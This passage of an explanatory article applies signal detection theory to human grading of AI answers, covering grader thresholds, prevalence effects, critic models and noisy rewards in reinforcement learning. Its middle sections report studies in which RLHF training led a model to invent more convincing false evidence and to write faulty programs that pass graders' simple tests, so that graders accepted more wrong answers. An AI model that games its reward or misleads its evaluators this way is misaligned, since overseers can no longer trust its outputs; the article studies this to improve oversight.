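Some researchers object that laboratory lies are unrealistic. A real investigator may know how the suspect normally behaves and can check the story against other statements, while the suspect has much more to lose. Investigators might discriminate better under those conditions, but the laboratory studies can't show whether they do.

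### The best threshold for given costs

To judge whether a grader flags too readily, we need to know how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a false flag costs C_F, a missed error costs C_M, and a share π of the answers is wrong. After reading an answer, the grader can compare the expected cost of flagging it, P(right)·C_F, with the expected cost of accepting it, P(wrong)·C_M. Flagging is cheaper when

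P(wrong)/P(right) > C_F/C_M.

The probabilities here take the evidence in the answer into account. By Bayes' rule, their ratio equals the odds before reading, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely this evidence is to come from a wrong answer than from a right one. The grader should therefore flag an answer when its likelihood ratio exceeds

β* = (1 − π)·C_F/(π·C_M).

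This is the best value of β, and because ln β = c·d′, the best value of c is

c* = ln β*/d′.

If 10% of answers are wrong and missing a wrong answer is as bad as flagging a right one, β* is 9. The best c is then 2.01 for the lay grader in the earlier example (d′ = 1.09) and 1.31 for the discriminating expert (d′ = 1.68). At these thresholds, the lay grader flags 7% of the wrong answers and 0.5% of the right ones, while the expert flags 32% of the wrong answers and 1.6% of the right ones.

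The expert flags more answers, both correct and incorrect, and has the lower c, though both graders require equally strong evidence before flagging an answer. Evidence that strong is rare at a d′ of 1.09, so a lay grader who wants to make as few mistakes as possible accepts almost every answer. This grader is right 90.2% of the time, barely more than the 90% from accepting every answer.

The same calculation applies to the tutors and lay people who judged GPT-4's labels. With a d′ of about 0.4 and 20% of the labels wrong, both groups would have maximised accuracy with a c of about 3.5, which in practice means accepting every label. The tutors' c was 0.71 and the lay people's was 1.03.

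The order of the thresholds can reverse if a missed error is much worse than a false flag. If it is nine times as bad, β* is 1 and the best c is 0 at every level of skill. If it is 20 times as bad, the best c is −0.73 for the lay grader and −0.47 for the discriminating expert, so the less skilled grader should now have the lower c.

According to research cited by Vogelsang and colleagues, fingerprint examiners wrongly declared a match for about 0.1% of pairs of prints from different fingers, but wrongly excluded about 8% of pairs from the same finger. The unequal consequences of these errors may explain the difference. A false match can help convict an innocent person, so examiners have good reason to demand strong evidence before declaring one. These rates don't translate directly into H and F, because examiners could also decline to give a verdict.

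### Separating skill from preference

Professionals rarely say how they weigh misses against false alarms, so researchers have to infer it from their decisions. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studies radiologists who diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, and whose diagnosis rates vary widely. The paper allows both skill and preferences to differ between radiologists. The usual analysis assumes that only preferences differ, and so concludes that a radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia more often is more worried about missing a case.

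Chan and colleagues' method relies on patients reaching radiologists more or less at random, so that pneumonia is about equally common among each radiologist's patients. Later records reveal some of the cases each radiologist missed. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist who sees 1,000 patients diagnoses it in 160 and misses 25 cases. That radiologist must have made 75 correct diagnoses and 85 false ones, so H is 75% and F is 85/900, or about 9%. In practice the true number of cases is uncertain, so Chan and colleagues describe skill and preferences as only "partially identified".

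Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who gave more patients a positive diagnosis also tended to miss more cases. If all the radiologists were equally skilled, their results would lie on one ROC curve, and those who made more positive diagnoses would miss fewer cases. Skill must therefore differ, because preferences alone can't produce this pattern.

*The role of diagnostic skill*, a summary in Microeconomic Insights, explains that less skilled radiologists diagnose more patients because radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false diagnosis. In the equal-variance model, this can happen even if all radiologists have the same aims. In the table below, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, a missed case counts as five times as bad as a false diagnosis, and each radiologist uses the best threshold for their own skill.

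| d′ | Best c | Patients diagnosed | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.20 | 131 | 10 |
| 2.0 | 0.29 | 164 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 0.39 | 178 | 36 |

The least skilled radiologist diagnoses the most patients and misses the most cases, but also has the highest c, which would normally suggest reluctance to diagnose. c rises because, as skill falls, the midpoint from which it is measured moves down further than the threshold does. The threshold falls from 1.70 to 1.14 standard deviations above the centre of the hump for healthy patients. Below a d′ of about 1.1, however, the best threshold rises again, and with these costs a radiologist with no skill would do best to diagnose nobody.

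Standard guidelines, which people often call for when diagnosis rates differ widely, can increase the total loss from errors. Requiring the least skilled radiologist in the table to diagnose only 131 patients would increase it slightly, from 294 to 301 (counting a false diagnosis as 1). Training that raised this radiologist's d′ to 2.0 would reduce it to 208. A company that tells all its graders to reject the same share of answers could have the same problem.

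### When errors become rare

According to the formula, graders should become more reluctant to flag as errors become rarer. People often do, and psychologists call the resulting rise in missed targets the low-prevalence effect. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists missed many more cancers in their daily work, where cancer is rare, than in a laboratory test with many cancer cases.

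*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested how this effect depends on expertise and feedback. It compared 25 novices with 21 professionals, most of them medical technologists. Blasts made up half of the first 120 images in each block and 20% of the next 240, but nobody told the participants about the change. Participants learned whether each response was correct in one block but not in the other.

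With feedback, both groups became more conservative when blasts became rare, but the professionals changed less. Lyu and colleagues suggest that experience may have given them more stable expectations. But people with a higher d′ also need a smaller change. When prevalence falls from 50% to 20%, ln β* rises by ln 4, or 1.39, regardless of how serious each type of mistake is, so the optimal change in c is 1.39/d′. The study's regression estimates for the blocks with feedback allow us to compare the observed changes with this optimum.

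| | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| d′ at 20% prevalence | 0.59 | 1.61 |
| c at 50% prevalence | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| c at 20% prevalence | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Actual change in c | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Best change in c | 2.35 | 0.86 |

The novices made only about 25% of the optimal change, and the professionals only about 30%. These figures are rough because they rely on group averages, but they give no reason to think the professionals adapted less well than the novices.

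Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly. Participants who had just finished the block with feedback kept a high criterion at the start of the next block, although half of the cells were blasts again. Among those who began without feedback, the professionals already had a criterion (c) of 0.37, compared with 0.04 for the novices. Lyu and colleagues think the professionals may have brought this caution from work, where blasts may be less common, but they do not know the rate at which blasts occur there.

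Some people become more willing to report a target as it becomes rarer. Lyu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people judged, without feedback, whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became less common, people started calling more of the purple ones blue. A similar change occurred when people judged whether research proposals were unethical. This effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, is less consistent in more realistic tasks.

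In the hip X-ray study, experts may have adjusted their threshold to the share of X-rays that showed fractures, even though participants received no feedback and didn't know that share. When it fell from 80% to 20%, the experts' c rose from −0.07 to 0.05, while the novices' fell from 0.00 to −0.11. The difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.04), but neither change was significant on its own. Even if the experts' change is real, it is far smaller than the optimal change of about 1.7 for their level of skill.

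*When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reports three experiments in which more than 2,200 people compared faces with ID photographs. Participants included police officers, security guards and bar staff, who check IDs at work, and people without such experience. The fake IDs showed a different person and made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the set. When fakes were rare, people accepted a larger share of them, and professionals did so as much as everyone else.

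The professionals showed no reliable advantage in d′. The groups differed slightly overall in the second experiment (p = 0.04), but no two groups differed significantly, and the third and largest experiment found no difference. Neither years of experience nor days of training predicted how many fakes the professionals accepted. Those who used digital aids at work accepted about 12 percentage points more fakes, but they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

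Lack of feedback may help explain why experience made so little difference. Only 97 of the 403 professionals whose current job included checking IDs said they received any feedback on it. An officer who lets an impostor through usually never finds out.

Feedback in the experiments made thresholds depend more strongly on prevalence. Weatherford and colleagues see this as a problem because it leads people to accept more fakes when fakes are rare. Raising the threshold for rejecting an ID is the right response to rare fakes if accepting a fake and delaying an honest traveller are equally bad, but not if accepting a fake is much worse. With 10% fakes, if accepting a fake is nine times as bad, this cancels the effect of prevalence and the best c is zero. When feedback is only "correct" or "incorrect", both mistakes count equally, so people can learn the wrong threshold.

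### How far this applies to AI answers

The formula for the best threshold applies to any two-way verdict, including one on an AI answer, so the best threshold for grading AI answers depends on how often they are wrong. An experiment in which half of the answers are wrong can give a good estimate of d′, but the graders will probably have a different c at work, where errors may be much rarer. Their d′ may also change somewhat. It was largely stable across prevalence levels in the blast-cell and X-ray studies, but in all three fake-ID experiments it was lower when fakes were rare than when they made up half of the set.

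Feedback is usually harder to give on AI answers than in a laboratory task. Weatherford and colleagues point out that if anyone knew whether each ID was genuine, no human screener would be needed, and the same is true of most grading. A company can still mix in some answers with gold labels and tell graders how they did on those. The blast-cell results suggest that this would change c more than d′, since feedback during the main task did not improve discrimination in either group. The company would therefore need to include a realistic share of wrong answers and tell graders which mistakes matter more. Otherwise, it could train them to use a threshold that suits only the test items.

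Blast cells also look much the same from year to year, so a pathologist can use the same cues for a whole career. AI errors change as developers release new models. Learning that one model invents references may help a grader little if the next model's references are real but its calculations are wrong. Knowledge of chemistry or medicine should stay useful longer than familiarity with a particular model's typical errors, but researchers need to measure d′ again on each new model's answers.

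The definition of an error can change too. Someone looking for blasts answers the same question about every cell, while a grader may have to decide whether an omission or misleading emphasis makes an answer wrong. If a model improves and makes few obvious errors, graders without feedback might start flagging smaller faults, as people did with the purple dots. Their false-flag rate would then rise, and the model would appear to have improved less than it had. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI answers, but a company could check by giving graders the same set of old answers every few months.

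Disagreement about the correct labels probably limits the comparison most. The two blast-cell studies drew on the same collection of images, but the first used only images on which all three specialists agreed, while about a quarter of the images Lyu and colleagues used in the second were disputed. Trained participants' d′ was between 2.2 and 2.7 in the first study and about 1.6 in the second, and novices' d′ was 1.45 and about 0.7, respectively. The participants and procedures also differed, so disputed labels may explain only part of the gap. The clinicians often disagreed with the Adversarial MedQA key, which shows that labels for difficult AI answers can be even less certain. A low d′ on such questions could therefore reflect unreliable labels as much as the graders' ability.

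## How convincing answers and warnings move the two measures

A grader's d′ and c depend on the answers as well as on the grader. When a company updates its model, both measures can change even if the graders know as much as before and apply the same standard. Explanations attached to the answers can also change d′ and c, as can the warnings and tools a company gives its graders.

### What polish does to the two curves

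Suppose the lay grader from the earlier example keeps the same threshold while a new version of the model writes more convincingly. In the table, "look better" means the evidence of error in an answer falls by half a standard deviation.

| Change in the answers | Wrong answers flagged (of 100) | Right answers flagged (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 20 | 1.09 | +0.29 |
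| All answers look better | 40 | 9 | 1.09 | +0.79 |
| Only wrong answers look better | 40 | 20 | 0.59 | +0.54 |
| Only right answers look better | 60 | 9 | 1.59 | +0.54 |

If every answer looks better, only c changes, as it would if the grader had become more lenient. If only the wrong answers look better, d′ falls as well. The catch rate drops from 60% to 40% in both cases.

More generally, if the evidence of error falls by x in wrong answers and by y in right ones, z(H) falls by x and z(F) falls by y. This changes d′ by y − x and raises c by (x + y)/2. So c rises whether polish makes the wrong answers, the right answers, or both more convincing, and a higher c after a model update doesn't show that the graders lowered their standards.

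### Graders before and after training

Wen and colleagues ran three versions of their experiment, each with a different substitute for human approval as the reward. Two versions used reading questions. In one, the reward model imitated people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and in the other it imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The third version used programs, and the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

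After the model was trained, graders accepted many more of its wrong answers. The false acceptance rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward model, much as it had with the task-specific one, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. These rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, which makes the comparison fair. But they give only the catch rate and can't be combined with figures for the full set of questions.

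The figures for the full set can show whether graders also accepted more right answers. The formulas for recovering H and F from published summaries also work for changes, so the changes in approval, error and correctness are enough to calculate the last two columns below. Changes are in percentage points of all answers.

| Training | Graders' error rate | Change in approval | Change in wrong answers accepted | Change in right answers accepted |
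|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 | +14.4 | −0.1 |

In the first row, correctness fell by 1.8 points. Wen and colleagues say that training barely improved correctness in general, so the other two rows are calculated as if it did not change. If correctness rose by one point, the figure for wrong answers would be half a point lower and the figure for right answers half a point higher.

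Almost all of the increase in approval was for wrong answers. If the training had made every answer look better, graders would have accepted more right answers too.

Calculating d′ and c also requires the level of approval, but the paper's text gives only the change in approval. For the general reward, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), a critique of the experiment, reports correctness of about 52% before training and 50% after. The reconstruction below uses those figures and tries three starting levels of approval.

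| Approval before training (assumed) | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% → 42% | 41% → 39% | 0.47 → 0.09 | −0.01 → +0.24 |
| 60% | 49% → 32% | 32% → 29% | 0.46 → 0.10 | +0.25 → +0.51 |
| 70% | 39% → 22% | 22% → 19% | 0.49 → 0.12 | +0.53 → +0.82 |

The level of c depends heavily on the assumed approval rate, but the changes in d′ and c don't. d′ falls from nearly 0.5 to about 0.1, and c rises by 0.25 to 0.3. The hump for wrong answers shifted toward being more convincing by a little under half a standard deviation, and the hump for right answers by about a tenth at most.

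With the task-specific reward, graders ended up making more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin. If about half of the answers were right, their d′ was around −0.4. For programs, Chandna and colleagues measured the model's accuracy before training at 35%. If accuracy stayed at that level, d′ fell by about 0.6.

These estimates pool all the graders, so they have the same problems as other pooled estimates. The increase in errors is less certain for programs (p = 0.049, with ten graders) than for the reading questions (p = 0.003 for each reward, with 35 graders).

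A change in c usually doesn't show whether the graders or the material changed. Here the material is the more likely cause, because graders didn't know which version of the model had written an answer and so could hardly have applied a more lenient standard to one version. They didn't become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on both versions' answers to reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540).

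The graders' comments suggest how the wrong answers improved. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing, while the original's were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The original model also tended to contradict itself when it argued for a wrong answer. Its faulty programs typically failed the grader's first test, whereas the trained model's could pass every test the grader wrote. In one example, the grader was fooled by the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but not by the original's, which passed 58.3%.

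The way training rewarded programs helps explain why d′ fell. Correct programs already pass the simple tests, so a reward for passing them can raise the scores of only the faulty ones. Because graders relied on similar tests, the training removed much of the evidence that had distinguished faulty programs from correct ones.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the gold labels and had graders judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false acceptances rose much less than with the substitute rewards. On the reading questions, graders often chose "unsure" because the model had learned to pick the right answer but not to explain it well. "Unsure" counted as a rejection, so graders can rate a more accurate model poorly if its explanations are poor.

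### The challenge to the training set-up

Chandna and colleagues reran the training for the reading questions with the general reward and found two serious flaws in it. The training code cut stories of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it rated 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story.

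In their reruns with the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of falling slightly.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the two flaws, but one of their tests doesn't fit this explanation. When they put both flaws back and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning must have made some difference. But accuracy had fallen by only about two points in the original experiment, so there was little to explain.

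In a version of the post on the online forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues reply that many companies without the largest computing budgets also shorten their inputs. They say they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because real people can't check long articles in the time available. But the people in their study could consult the story, so the reward model had less information than they did.

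Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and their criticism does not undermine its finding that people who read these answers had more trouble telling right from wrong. They question whether ordinary training would produce such answers. A model that can't see the relevant passage has to argue without it, whether its answer is right or wrong, so its arguments for right and wrong answers will probably look alike. With the full story, it could support right answers with real quotations, which might raise d′. Its remaining mistakes might also be more convincing than before, and nobody has asked people to grade the answers from the repaired version.

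The results for programs are better supported. The training code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

### Explanations that make every suggestion look better

Explanations can raise c without further training of the model. In the Seoul National University Hospital study, where radiology readers worked with GPT-5 or GPT-4o, better rationales made readers less likely to reject both correct and incorrect suggestions. If a rejection counts as a flag, F and H both fell, so c must have risen.

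Better discrimination can't explain this pattern, because it would not have led readers to reject fewer of the incorrect suggestions. The simplest explanation is that a good rationale made any suggestion look better, as in the second row of the polish table. Knowing that H and F both fell isn't enough to tell what happened to d′. It would have fallen if H dropped further than F on the z scale, and risen if F dropped further. Readers may also have learned that the model with the better rationales was usually right and become more willing to accept its suggestions, which would be a change in their own threshold.

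In Kim and colleagues' study of the fictional AI Theta, adding an explanation mainly raised c, while links to sources mainly raised d′. Readers can check an answer against its sources, but an explanation from the same model may be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

### Telling graders to be sceptical

If polish makes graders accept too much, warning them may help. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such a warning with 131 people at Paderborn University and online. Participants classified 216 images, either as real or AI-generated pictures or as one of two types of geometric form. They did this once alone and once with advice from a supposed AI system. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, dropped in steps to 45%, then returned to 90%.

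All participants were told that the system was very good but could make mistakes. Half were also told that human intuition is a useful guide to its errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the system.

Peters and Scharlau analysed the results with a Bayesian version of signal detection theory, which estimates each person's d′ and c together with the group averages and gives a range of plausible values for each. This suits the design because wrong advice was much rarer than right advice, so estimates based on it are less certain. Here d′ measures how well people classified the images, not how well they spotted wrong advice, so the effect of the advice is the difference between a person's d′ with and without it.

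Advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the warned group and 0.89 in the unwarned group, with widely overlapping plausible ranges. According to the abstract, the warning made performance worse, but the paper's discussion reports no change, with a slight tendency toward worse performance. Warned participants gained a little less from correct advice (by 0.13), but the groups did not clearly differ when the advice was wrong.

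The published counts also make it possible to calculate how well people spotted wrong advice, treating rejection as a flag.

| Group | Wrong advice rejected (H) | Right advice rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 56% | 15% | 1.19 | +0.45 |
| Not warned | 54% | 14% | 1.17 | +0.49 |

The warning barely changed either measure. A Bayesian test on the counts favours no difference between the groups by about 12 to 1 for wrong advice and 25 to 1 for right advice, though it treats each person's decisions as independent.

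A warning that did work would probably have reduced accuracy in this experiment. About 80% of the advice was right, and at a d′ of 1.18 the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is a c of about 1.2. Both groups' thresholds were already well below that, so they rejected too much advice. They classified about 79% of the images correctly, roughly what they would have achieved by accepting everything. Extra scepticism would have helped only when the advice was at its worst, at 45% accuracy, where the best c is about −0.2.

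Differences between individuals support the view that distrust works like a threshold. People who said they trusted the advice more gained more from it when it was right (r = 0.38) and lost more when it was wrong (r = −0.39). If trust had followed the quality of each piece of advice, the most trusting people would have gained from right advice without losing as much from wrong advice. Stated trust fell when the advice got worse and did not recover when the advice improved, although people's performance returned to its earlier level.

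This warning was mild and was given only once, to people who had just heard that the system was very good. Peters and Scharlau cite a study by Bo and colleagues (2024) in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance. A stronger or more persistent warning may therefore have more effect.

### Critiques that report real and imaginary errors

Unlike a warning, a critique gives graders information about a particular answer by pointing to a suspected error that they can check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write critiques of code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers could adjust how many problems it reported, and settings that caught more real bugs also produced more false reports. Adjusting the model this way is therefore like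 changing a 
threshold to move along an ROC curve.

Whether such a tool improves a grader's discrimination depends on how the grader uses it. Suppose critiques persuade the lay grader to flag half of the 40 wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted, and a quarter of the 80 right ones. The grader now flags 80 wrong answers and 40 right ones, as the sceptical expert does, and d′ is still 1.09. The critic has a d′ of 0.67 on the answers the grader would have accepted, but a grader who follows every critique without checking it only lowers their threshold. If the grader checked the critiques, dismissed half of the false ones and kept all the real ones, the number of right answers flagged would drop to 30 and d′ would rise to 1.37.

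McAleese and colleagues found some evidence that people can do this filtering. Teams of a person and the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. But the number of imaginary bugs doesn't give the false-flag rate, F, because a grader who rejects a program over an imaginary bug still reaches the right verdict if the program also contains a real one. To measure F, researchers have to give graders critiques of correct programs and count how many of the programs they reject.

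Critics also need testing on errors that already fool people. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on helping evaluators, whether with critiques, test cases or debates between models, has not done this. A critic trained on obvious bugs may miss the same errors that graders miss. It would then help little with the wrong answers that graders most often accept, but it would still raise false alarms on right answers.

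## What discrimination and threshold imply for a training signal

A developer can use graders' verdicts to reward a model, select training examples, choose between two answers, or measure how often a model is wrong. Discrimination helps with all four, while scepticism helps with one and makes little or no difference to the others.

| Use | Lay grader | Sceptical expert | Discriminating expert |
|---|---|---|---|
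| Reward: gap between right and wrong answers (J) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Filter: share of accepted answers that are right, if 10% of all answers are right | 18% | 25% | 31% |
| Comparison: chance of picking the right answer over a wrong one | 78% | 78% | 88% |
| Measurement: standard error of a 30% error rate, from 1,000 answers | 3.7 points | 3.9 points | 2.6 points |

### Acceptance as a reward

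In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of answer that earned more. Suppose acceptance pays 1 and rejection pays 0. A right answer then earns 1 − F on average and a wrong one earns 1 − H, so the reward gap is

J = (1 − F) − (1 − H) = H − F.

The lay grader gives right answers a reward of 0.80 and wrong ones 0.40, the sceptical expert gives 0.60 and 0.20, and the discriminating expert gives 0.80 and 0.20. The sceptical expert gives lower rewards than the lay grader for both right and wrong answers, but the gap between the two rewards (J) is 0.40 for both graders. Changing the lay grader's threshold would hardly widen this gap, because at a d′ of 1.09 no threshold gives a J above 0.42.

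Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when grading errors are random, meaning that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted and every right answer the same chance of being rejected. If w is the share of a model's answers to a question that are wrong, then in the simplest version of their theory

rate of change of w = −η · (J/σ) · [w(1 − w)]²,

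where η is a learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. A negative J means that the grader accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, as Wen and colleagues' graders seem to have done after the task-specific training.

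As long as J is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change the final result. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. By the same rule, the lay grader and the sceptical expert would each need about 2.5 times as many steps as a perfect grader, and the discriminating expert about 1.7 times as many. The theory also assumes that the model sometimes gets the question right, because rewards can't strengthen an answer the model never gives.

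To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly reversed some of the automatic tests' verdicts and averaged five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers accepted (1 − H) | Right answers flagged (F) | Problems solved after training |
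|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results follow the order of J, and learning reverses direction near J = 0, as predicted. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a small gap. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models write longer answers, which the training software scores as zero if they exceed the length limit. This would push J even lower. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

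In other experiments, the amount of random error a model could tolerate varied. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers, the programs or models that check answers during training. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% on a set of maths problems when trained with clean rewards and 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed (a J of 0.2). Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was higher, at 0.4. In another study, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

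That last study trained for a fixed time and used a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour. In Rad and colleagues' equations, learning stops where such a penalty balances the reward. A smaller J weakens the reward's effect, so the model stops closer to its original behaviour. Random errors can therefore also reduce final accuracy, and more training won't necessarily make up for them.

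### What normalisation does to the reward

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with others to the same question. It takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The gap between right and wrong answers then becomes J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q is the share of answers that the grader accepts. Since q depends on the threshold, the lay grader and the sceptical expert no longer always give the same signal.

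| J/σ when the share of right answers is | Lay grader | Sceptical expert | Discriminating expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.37 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.37 |

When most answers are wrong, the sceptical expert accepts few answers, and normalisation gives each acceptance more weight. The expert's signal is then about 16% stronger than the lay grader's. Once the model gets most answers right, the lay grader's signal is stronger by the same margin.

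This may explain why the two runs with a J of 0.3 ended differently. At the start, J/σ was about 1.56 when all the errors were rejections of right answers and 0.68 when they were all acceptances of wrong ones. The difference in training signal was smaller because training used groups of eight answers. If the verifier accepts only 4% of answers, most groups contain no accepted answer and so provide no training signal. Adjusted for this, the signals were about 0.75 and 0.60.

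Rad and colleagues offer a different explanation based on their formulas for late training, but those formulas seem to imply the opposite. According to the formulas, w eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the verifier never rejects a right answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. A much longer run might therefore have reversed the ranking.

A developer who knows H and F can also correct the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose what they call a backward correction:

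corrected reward = (reward − (1 − H))/J.

The corrected rewards for acceptance and rejection are 1.5 and −1 with the lay grader, 2 and −0.5 with the sceptical expert, and 1.33 and −0.33 with the discriminating expert. In each case, right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. The correction widens the gap between the two rewards to 1/J without adding information, so the rewards vary more when the grader discriminates poorly.

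GRPO's normalisation would undo this correction because the corrected reward is a linear function of the original one. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same numbers with or without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore bypass the normalisation. Their alternative, the forward correction, needs only F. It gives accepted answers a weight of F and rejected ones a weight of F − 1, so the average weight is zero for right answers and −J for wrong ones.

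Cai and colleagues tested both corrections on a small maths model, using a verifier that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right answers in ordinary formats and 45% in awkward ones. Average accuracy on six problem sets was 20.3% before training. It fell to 17.6% after training with uncorrected rewards, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. J was at least 0.35 for every format, so under the theory of random errors, accuracy should have improved slowly even without a correction. But the errors weren't random in the way the theory assumes, because they depended on the format and the verifier always gave the same verdict on the same answer to the same question.

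The gains were smaller with a real verifier. Cai and colleagues used a set of rules to check final answers, had a small language model recheck some of the rejected ones to estimate F, and applied the forward correction. Across four models, this added 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with the rules alone. Using a language model as the only judge gave worse results than the rules for all four models. A lower J may explain why. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of maths problems, a rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones (J = 0.90), while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones (J = 0.50).

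### Acceptance as a filter

Developers also have models answer many questions, then keep only the accepted answers as training examples. By Bayes' rule, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − F)/(1 − H). This factor is 2 for the lay grader, 3 for the sceptical expert and 4 for the discriminating expert. If 10% of the answers are right, the odds start at 1 to 9.

| Grader | Accepted answers that are right | Right answers kept (of 100) | Answers graded per right answer kept |
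|---|---|---|---|
| Lay grader | 18% | 80 | 12.5 |
| Sceptical expert | 25% | 60 | 16.7 |
| Discriminating expert | 31% | 80 | 12.5 |

Scepticism improves the filter, although it did not improve J. A sceptical grader rejects a quarter of the right answers that the lay grader would have kept, which may not matter if the model can easily write more. But when so few answers are right to begin with, most of the answers that even the discriminating expert accepts are wrong.

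The lay grader can match the discriminating expert's 31% by being even stricter, flagging about 89% of wrong answers and 54% of right ones. The team would then have to grade about 22 answers for each right one it kept, compared with 12.5 for the expert. Using the lay grader would be cheaper if producing and grading each answer cost less than 57% of what it costs with the expert.

A stricter threshold can't always keep raising the share of accepted answers that are right. In the equal-variance model, a lay grader strict enough to accept only 1% of wrong answers would still accept 11% of right ones, so about 55% of the accepted answers would be right. But if some wrong answers looked as good as the best right ones, so that even the strictest filter accepted 2% of wrong answers for every 10% of right ones, that share could never exceed 36%.

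*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limit depends on the slope of the ROC curve where the grader accepts almost nothing. The rest of the curve gives little information about that slope, so a developer can't use tests of a lenient filter to predict how a strict one will perform. On one school maths problem, accuracy was similar across verifiers when the model could make only a few attempts, but very different when it could make many. The limit also matters for rewards, because the paper shows that as the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy in reinforcement learning approaches the output of such a filter.

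A filter's catch rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had strong and weak models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set. The accepted programs from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Several of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. Rejecting right answers is less of a problem in this setup, because the model can try again.

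When Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm done by accepting a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even with free computing. Problems that need many attempts tend to be those the model rarely solves, and a filter does poorly on them. If 1% of the answers to a problem are right, only 4% of those the discriminating expert accepts will be right.

Gupta and Joshi report that practitioners receive conflicting advice about whether to maximise J or precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. Part of the disagreement may come from different uses of the verdicts. Precision measures the quality of a training set filtered by the verdicts, while J measures how strongly a reward based on them favours right answers. The lay grader and the sceptical expert have the same J but different precision.

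### Choosing between two answers

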